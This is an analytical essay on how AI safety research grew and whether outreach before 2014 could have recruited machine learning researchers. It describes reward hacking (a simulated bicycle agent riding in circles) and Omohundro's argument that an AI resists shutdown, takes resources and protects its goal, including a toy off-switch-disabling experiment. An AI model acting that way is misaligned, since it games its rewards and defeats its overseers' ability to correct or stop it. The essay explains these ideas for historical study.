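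Applications to MATS give some idea of how many people now want to enter the field. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 2,210 completed applications for about 120 places in the tenth programme, in summer 2026, up from 1,184 applications for the sixth. Transformer reports a roughly 20-fold increase over three years. The share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28% between the sixth and ninth programmes, so MATS was not attracting only beginners. The figure for the tenth is 8%, but a quarter of that programme's applicants are missing from the education categories, so the drop may not be real.

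### Research that skips peer review

Many of the people who entered through this network still publish outside machine learning's usual venues. In a 2025 survey of former MATS fellows, 95% of the 106 respondents whose cohort was known worked at an AI safety organisation, according to MATS's figures for each cohort. About a third had published a paper at a leading conference since the programme. Recent fellows had had little time to publish, which lowers that share, but successful fellows were probably more likely to respond, which would raise it.

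The reasons for skipping peer review have changed since Muehlhauser listed his in 2011. Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to spend time on a paper at all. Ordinary machine learning researchers also post their work online before review, and many readers have seen the important papers before the conference.

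Other reasons for avoiding ML venues are closer to the old ones. In 2023 Krueger listed those that safety researchers outside universities had given him: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write ML papers, or they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. Some researchers who work on language have complained that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't take part in the main conferences. An external reviewer made a similar complaint about a MIRI paper in 2016.

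This habit affects the conference counts, which include only nine papers on control even though Redwood Research and others work on it full time. The fall in the safety organisations' share of papers therefore exaggerates how far outsiders have overtaken them in research as a whole. The habit also complicates the style explanation, because applications have risen even though the field has kept much of the early community's way of publishing.

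Publishing at a conference doesn't guarantee that safety research is useful. Corm (2026), in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, used Anthropic's model Claude to build a database of nearly 4,000 papers. Corm, a former financial trader new to the field, thought most of them were not substantive and that their authors were mainly trying to publish novel work and get cited. This is one newcomer's impression, but it is what one would expect if researchers joined because the subject had become good for their careers.

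### Three predictions

Safety research grew only a little in the first few years after 2016, when "Concrete Problems" presented it in ML's own terms. This suggests that style was not the main obstacle. By 2019 the main conferences were accepting nine safety papers a year, and more than half of those had backing from a safety organisation or funder. Only three of the 70 entries on the list of technical organisations date from 2017 to 2019.

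A new research agenda takes time to produce papers, however, because students must choose a topic, learn the methods and finish a project. The share of safety papers nearly tripled between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect. Better presentation may have contributed, along with new money and the undergraduates who had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky a few years earlier. Style can therefore explain some of the early growth, but only dozens of papers a year.

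The timing explanation predicts a rise after 2022, and the large increase did come then. About 95% of the safety papers in the classification date from 2023 or later. If the share had kept rising at its average rate from 2019 to 2022, there would have been about 470 safety papers in 2026, or about 210 if the trend is measured from 2020 instead. There were 999, so between half and four-fifths of them are beyond what the earlier trend would predict. The range is wide because the early numbers are so small.

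Better AI could have attracted researchers by making the danger easier to believe in or by giving them something to study. The second explanation fits the topics they chose better, since scheming and control together have 43 papers, while hostile inputs and red-teaming have 584. Researchers who had come to fear losing control of AI would presumably have written more about systems that deceive their developers. The comparison is only suggestive, because deception is hard to study without very capable models and some of that work appears outside the conferences.

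If incentives were the main obstacle, research should have grown once jobs and funding were available. Funding specifically for safety began early, with the Future of Life Institute's grants in 2015, the Berkeley center in 2016 and the company teams. Four years after the first grants, there were still only nine conference papers. By 2026, about five in six safety papers had no tracked organisation or funder, so dedicated funding can't directly explain most of the growth.

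Ordinary career rewards may explain more. After ChatGPT, companies needed models that followed instructions and resisted misuse, and a doctoral student could work on these problems without leaving machine learning. Researchers could earn citations even earlier. The articles that ETO counted for 2017 to 2022 averaged 33 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, but that average includes popular subjects such as fairness, so it is weak evidence about research on extinction. In 2022 the organisers of a NeurIPS workshop still offered $50,000 in prizes to researchers who explained how their work related to existential risk, according to *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*. They believed it was the first workshop at a leading ML conference to discuss that risk explicitly.

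The effects of timing and incentives are hard to separate after 2022 because the same language models changed both. Within about a year, they made the danger more credible, let researchers run inexpensive experiments and created commercial demand for the results. Hinton and Bengio also began to warn about extinction during that time, which made the subject more respectable. Separating the two effects would require a period in which AI improved but jobs and prestige did not, and no such period has occurred.

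A lack of places has become a clear obstacle for people who want to work on safety full time. MATS turned away about 19 of every 20 applicants in 2026. Some of them would not have made good researchers, but if even a tenth of all applicants were suitable, the programme could not have taken all the suitable ones.

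## Could outreach in machine learning's own terms have worked before 2014?

AI safety programmes now reject most of their applicants, but in 2010 almost no machine learning researchers were seeking to join the field. Publication counts can't show whether the early community could have attracted more of them, because nobody published anything like "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" until 2016. The best available test is to describe a hypothetical earlier attempt and check whether each part of it could have worked.

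### An attempt in 2010

Suppose the Singularity Institute had paid two people with machine learning doctorates in 2010 to write such a paper with an established researcher. They would have submitted it to NIPS or ICML, run a workshop there every year from 2011, and given small grants to doctoral students. Everything else would have happened as it did, including the ImageNet result in 2012 and Bostrom's book in 2014.

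Outreach before 2014 would count as having worked if, by the end of 2016, at least five people with ML training were working mainly on safety because of it. Even five would have mattered, because DeepMind and OpenAI together had only about seven early safety researchers.

For such outreach to work before 2014, machine learning researchers needed problems they could study with the systems of the time. Someone they respected had to present those problems, enough researchers had to take an interest, and the recruits had to stay until jobs appeared.

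### Research problems before 2014

Nearly half of the 170 works that Amodei and colleagues cite date from before 2014. Many of these are general statistics or economics, including a 1923 paper on farm experiments, rather than safety research. But by then researchers had already studied some version of each of the paper's five problems.

Distributional shift was the easiest problem to pose. In 2000 Hidetoshi Shimodaira published the method of reweighting training examples that Amodei and colleagues describe, and by 2009 there was a book on the subject. The speech recordings that Amodei and colleagues suggested for their experiment came from a collection released in 1992.

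Research on safe exploration was nearly as advanced. In 2012 Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel proposed that a robot should explore only places it could return from, and tested the idea on simulated Mars rovers. Abbeel later helped found the Berkeley center.

ML researchers had encountered reward hacking in the 1990s. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They gave the agent small extra rewards for heading towards the goal, a technique called shaping. It learned to ride in circles because it earned rewards while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

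Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, explained such failures and gave a cure. The designer gives every position *s* a score Φ(*s*), such as minus the distance to the goal, and rewards the agent only for the change in that score. Leaving out the usual discount for later rewards, the extra reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ is

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

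Suppose each lap brings the bicycle 5 metres closer to the goal and then takes it 5 metres away again. With 1 point per metre gained and no penalty for metres lost, every lap earns 5 points, and the agent can keep circling for ever. The corrected reward also subtracts 1 point per metre lost, so a lap earns 5 − 5 = 0. Extra rewards of this form never change which behaviour is best.

So by 1999 the field had an example of reward hacking, an explanation and a partial remedy, which Stuart Russell helped find. The remedy covers only the extra rewards and does nothing if the main goal is wrong. ML researchers also knew of commercial cases before 2014. For example, if a program shows popular advertisements in larger type, more people click on them, and a brief burst of popularity can become permanent.

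Scalable supervision had a partial basis in inverse reinforcement learning. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a program could perform almost as well as an expert by the expert's own standard, even if it never found the exact reward function. Both methods require someone who already does the task well, and they don't help with work that people cannot judge.

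In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Peter Dayan also described a system in which a top-level program sets tasks for lower-level ones and rewards them for completing those tasks. Amodei and colleagues list this as a promising approach to supervision. They add that the lower-level programs might not serve the top one's real goals, just as an AI might not serve its users' goals.

Side effects had the least ML work behind them. In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni asked AI researchers to formalise Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must not harm people, but they dealt mainly with programs that plan rather than learn. The timing explanation gets some support from Amodei and colleagues, who suggest that side effects and reward hacking had received little study because harmful side effects are more likely in complex surroundings and an agent may need some sophistication to exploit its reward dangerously.

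Simple versions of safety problems could be demonstrated without advanced systems. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents small test worlds for learning agents. Two learning algorithms got high rewards in them but failed the tests of side effects and reward hacking, as expected, because neither had a mechanism for detecting what the reward left out. The algorithms of 2010 had no such mechanism either, so a student could have shown the same failure then.

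| Problem | Earlier work | Could have been an experiment in 2010 | Needed later systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional shift | Reweighting (2000), a book (2009) | A speech recogniser's confidence on noisy recordings | Systems that recognise when people are testing them |
| Safe exploration | Exploring only where a robot can get back (2012) | Simulated rovers and helicopters | Exploration by agents with deep neural networks |
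| Reward hacking | The circling bicycle (1998), its explanation (1999) | Agents that exploit a bad reward in a small simulation | Agents that deceive the people who reward them |
| Scalable supervision | Learning rewards from behaviour (2000, 2004) | Pole-balancing with the reward hidden in most attempts | Work too complex for people to check |
| Side effects | A proposal for planning programs (1994) | A grid with a few breakable objects | Surroundings too rich for anyone to list what could break |

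Someone could therefore have written most of the 2016 list in 2010. But the problems that already had the largest literature, distributional shift and safe exploration, were also the least related to the fear of losing control of AI, so the researchers who were easiest to recruit might have added little to work on that danger.

### Omohundro's paper

Omohundro (2007) had already stated the early community's main concern clearly in *The Basic AI Drives*, arguing that even an AI system with a harmless goal would behave harmfully unless people designed it very carefully. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the first AGI conference, which few ML researchers followed.

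*AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is the transcript of a ten-minute version of Omohundro's argument, which he gave at a workshop after that conference. His example was a robot whose goal is to play chess. Like Yudkowsky's block-stacking agent, the robot has a reason to avoid being switched off. It also has reasons to take computers and energy that would help it play, whoever owns them, and to keep its goal from changing, because a later version with another goal might not play chess. A capable robot would treat any barrier its designers set up against this as a problem to solve. Omohundro said the argument applied equally to neural networks, theorem provers and every other design at the conference.

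He also described reward hacking. If the robot's goal is to maximize its internal count of wins, it can raise the count without playing. He thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal as what they wanted to happen in the world. Amodei and colleagues were less optimistic, since an agent can check the world only through imperfect senses.

An ML researcher could have turned the off-switch argument into a small experiment. Suppose a program has 10 turns and earns 1 point for each turn it plays. A person will switch it off after turn 3, but it can spend its first turn disabling the switch. It earns 3 points if it leaves the switch alone and 9 if it disables it. A standard learning algorithm of the time would have found the better strategy by trial and error. *AI Safety Gridworlds* mentions that OpenAI's collection of training tasks later included problems about interrupting an agent,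 based on the old exercise of balancing a pole on a cart.

A reviewer in 2010 might well have replied that the designer should subtract 10 points for touching the switch. Omohundro was concerned with what happens after that, when a capable system finds some other way to stay on. No system in 2010 could have done this unprompted, so the experiment would have given students a problem to work on but would not have convinced many sceptics that the problem was serious.

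### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

Credible researchers could have presented these problems, and some of them spent months discussing the long-term future of AI. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the subject in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. The panel's task, according to AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*, included judging the "myths and potential realities" behind people's anxieties.

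AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the two chairs. Among them were Ng, who had co-written the papers on shaping and inverse reinforcement learning, and Etzioni, who had co-written the 1994 paper on robots that must not harm people. Tom Mitchell, Tom Dietterich and Sebastian Thrun, all leading ML researchers, were also on the list. Nobody on the list came from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute, and neither Russell nor the heads of the main deep learning laboratories took part.

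The AAAI panel on long-term AI futures met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about large-scale loss of control of AI systems. The subgroup on these questions suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". It also wanted to shift attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

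The panel's members did agree that more research into understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, "to minimize unexpected outcomes". Some also wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion and find out how likely it was. The first recommendation is close to what Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016, so a paper about accidents would probably have interested some of the panel.

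The chairs took their findings to the field at IJCAI's July 2009 conference in Pasadena, which scheduled an hour-long session with Mitchell, Dietterich and four other panel members as speakers (IJCAI, 2009). But the panel had no grants to offer and set no research problems. Horvitz and Selman (2012) republished the findings, still titled *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, in a book about the singularity.

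Its main successor came in 2014, when Horvitz persuaded Stanford to host studies of AI's effects every five years for a century. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) listed 18 topics for these studies, two of which were the safety of autonomous systems and loss of control. Horvitz wrote that research could ease people's fears by showing that the feared outcomes could not happen, or by finding ways to make them less likely. He also expected missed opportunities to apply AI to keep doing more harm than the problems that worried some people.

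In the slides for *Intelligence Explosion*, a talk given about five years after the panel, Selman gave two reasons for the panel's lack of urgency. The first was that warnings had come from outside AI and had felt too alarmist, which supports the style explanation. The second was the state of the technology. He wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were at last beginning to see and hear. In 2005, by contrast, Thrun's self-driving car Stanley had driven around "blind".

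The slides recommend "Friendly AI by design" and credit the idea to Russell, although "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term. Selman may have been citing the version he knew, but the credit suggests that ideas spread further among AI researchers when they came from someone like Russell. Such a person would probably have been hard to recruit in 2010. In 1994 Russell had already asked what would happen if AI succeeded, but he did not raise the risk at a major AI conference until 2013.

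### The Singularity Summits

The early community's largest outreach effort, the Singularity Summit, reached an audience beyond AI researchers. The Singularity Institute founded it in 2006 with Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel and held it every year until 2012, at first in the San Francisco Bay Area and later sometimes in New York. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, it regularly drew more than 800 people and had about 25 speakers each year.

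Several of the speakers knew machine learning well. Thrun spoke in 2006 and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2009. Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Russell, spoke in 2007 and 2012. The neural network researcher Terry Sejnowski spoke in 2010, as did Legg and Hassabis, who founded DeepMind that year. The institute could therefore attract well-known AI researchers. But Hinton, Bengio and LeCun do not appear in the programmes, and the AI researchers who did speak mostly talked about their own work. Hassabis, for example, spoke about a new approach to building AGI.

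Safety had to compete with many other subjects. In 2011 Yudkowsky spoke about open problems in Friendly AI on a programme that also covered regenerative medicine, the end of economic growth and a Russian project to achieve immortality by 2045. The New Atlantis (2009) described most of the talks on the first day of the 2009 Summit as "rather dry and technical", yet too short to give more than an overview. An ML researcher could have spent the weekend there without finding a problem to work on.

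The Summits did reach someone who later co-wrote that kind of list. The 2012 programme includes a session with young Thiel Fellows, among them one named Olah, evidently Christopher Olah, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems" four years later. The programme does not show whether the event influenced him.

The Summits may also have made the subject harder to raise with AI researchers. Horvitz and Selman named Kurzweil as the best-known proponent of the utopian view that their panel doubted, and some panel members thought his book *The Singularity Is Near* had helped create a false sense of urgency among the public. Kurzweil would have been famous without the Summits, but the institute had tied its name to his. Around the time it became MIRI, the institute sold the "Singularity" brand to Singularity University, according to Timelines Wiki.

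### Reasons to expect little interest

Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper, subtitled "a call to arms", is the closest thing to a test of early outreach. The two AI researchers presented a safety problem in technical language at AAAI, a main conference. Their language and choice of conference were not enough to draw much follow-up work, and 22 years later Amodei and colleagues still found little earlier work on side effects. The test is imperfect, since Weld and Etzioni addressed a part of the field that machine learning soon overtook, and one paper is a much smaller effort than an annual workshop with grants.

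The panel gives similar evidence. Etzioni and Ng had both worked on relevant problems and spent months on the panel, yet both still publicly dismissed fears of superintelligence in 2015. Two of the 25 members (8%), Selman and Michael Wellman, helped found the Berkeley center in 2016, but they joined after deep learning had succeeded and Open Philanthropy had offered more than $5 million.

The weakness of AI in 2010 would have limited interest further. Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI scientists openly called the pace of progress "somewhat disappointing", and the field had been through several rounds of hype. A young researcher who said AI might become dangerous would have been predicting a success that colleagues no longer expected. Most researchers were also working on methods that deep learning soon replaced. Selman notes that many had moved away from neural networks and few had predicted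 their return. Some results from 2010, such as methods for learning rewards, would have stayed useful after that change, but others would have lost most of their value within a few years.

In a comment evidently by Dan Hendrycks on *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), a LessWrong discussion, he says that his paper on existential risk for ML researchers, published as late as 2022, was about a year ahead of its time. Another reader replied that an early paper gives others more time to build on it. Both points could apply to a paper published in 2010, which might have attracted almost nobody at first and still have been available to cite when interest grew.

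The same discussion helps explain why the early community did not try. It was mainly about outreach to the general public, but several answers apply to ML researchers too. One participant recalled that in the early 2000s, people in the community thought insight mattered far more than resources, and imagined a bright person building AI in a basement. Anyone who believed that had little reason to reach out to a large academic field. Another participant, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, said that even around 2019 nobody was free to take on most outreach projects. Others warned against judging in hindsight, since the community could have prepared for many futures that never came.

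### Whether recruits would have stayed

Outreach before 2014 could have produced recruits at the right time. A student who began a doctorate in 2011 would have finished around 2016, when DeepMind, OpenAI and Berkeley were starting to hire and had trouble finding people who both cared about safety and knew machine learning.

Keeping recruits until 2016 would have been harder. Before the Future of Life Institute's grants of 2015, hardly any money was available specifically for ML safety research, so a student needed a supervisor who would accept the topic under another name. From 2013, that student could also have taken a well-paid deep learning job at Google or Facebook. Students who had joined out of interest in a technical problem, rather than worry about where AI was heading, would have had little reason to refuse.

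### Caution or excitement

Early outreach might also have produced more people who wanted to build AGI. To make researchers worry in 2010, the community had to convince them that human-level AI was possible within their lifetimes, which most doubted. Anyone persuaded would have seen a great opportunity as well as a danger.

The institute's contacts at the Summits helped DeepMind find its first large investor. Forbes (2009) reported that two hedge fund managers had flown in from London for that year's Summit because they considered the singularity vital to their long-term investments. A commentary printed with the panel's findings in 2012 predicted that more and more people would become involved in the singularity, "mostly for happy reasons".

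In the 2023 discussion, one participant called every newcomer to AI safety a liability, because capable people can do great damage by accident. Another cited OpenAI as a plan that had sped up AI development. These worries are reasonable for an appeal based on superintelligence, but they apply less to a paper about accidents, which can interest people who think AGI is centuries away. Such a paper would have created less excitement than the Summits did, but it would also have done less to explain why anyone should fear losing control. This safer outreach would therefore probably have been less effective at recruiting people to work on that danger.

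### An estimate

Suppose about 2,000 researchers were active in machine learning in 2010. To count as a recruit, a researcher has to pass the three steps towards joining the field and still be working on safety at the end of 2016. The table gives guesses for the share who pass each step and the share who stay. In the last column, one share varies from low to high while the other three stay at their middle values.

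| Step | Low | Middle | High | Recruits in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hear the case | 10% | 20% | 30% | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| Take it seriously | 5% | 15% | 30% | 1 to 6 |
| Find a problem and a post | 2% | 10% | 30% | 0.6 to 9 |
| Still work on safety in 2016 | 30% | 50% | 70% | 1.8 to 4.2 |

With the middle values, 400 people hear the case, 60 take it seriously, six start work and three remain. The attempt gains nobody if every share is low and 38 people if every share is high, but the four guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. A reasonable range is from zero to about ten people, so the attempt would probably have missed its target of five.

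Later evidence gives some support to the guesses about jobs. In 2022, when jobs existed, about a third of the researchers who accepted the alignment argument and told Gates whether they would work on alignment were interested or already doing so. Hobbhahn's estimate for the academics he talked to was below one in ten. In 2010, with almost no jobs or grants, the share could easily have been 2%.

Three recruits would still have mattered. If they had started at the beginning of 2012, they would have done 15 years of work between them by the end of 2016, and a recruit who became a professor could have trained students. The estimate leaves out both those students, most of whom would have started after 2016, and people who joined later anyway but might have joined sooner.

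The result depends most on the share of people who find both a problem to work on and a post. Better writing could have helped with the first by giving a clear list of problems, but somebody also had to pay for the posts. At the high value, 18 people would have needed them. If a doctoral student cost £30,000 a year, 18 students would have cost £2.7 million over five years. The £1.4 million that Thiel invested in DeepMind would have paid for about nine, but he was looking for a return, and the Singularity Institute did not have that much money.

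The number of recruits the early community may have lost because of its style also depends on what share of the researchers who took the case seriously could find a problem to work on and a post. If a better paper had doubled the number who took it seriously, from 15% to 30%, the field would have gained 0.6 of a researcher by 2016 if that share was 2%, and nine if it was 30%.
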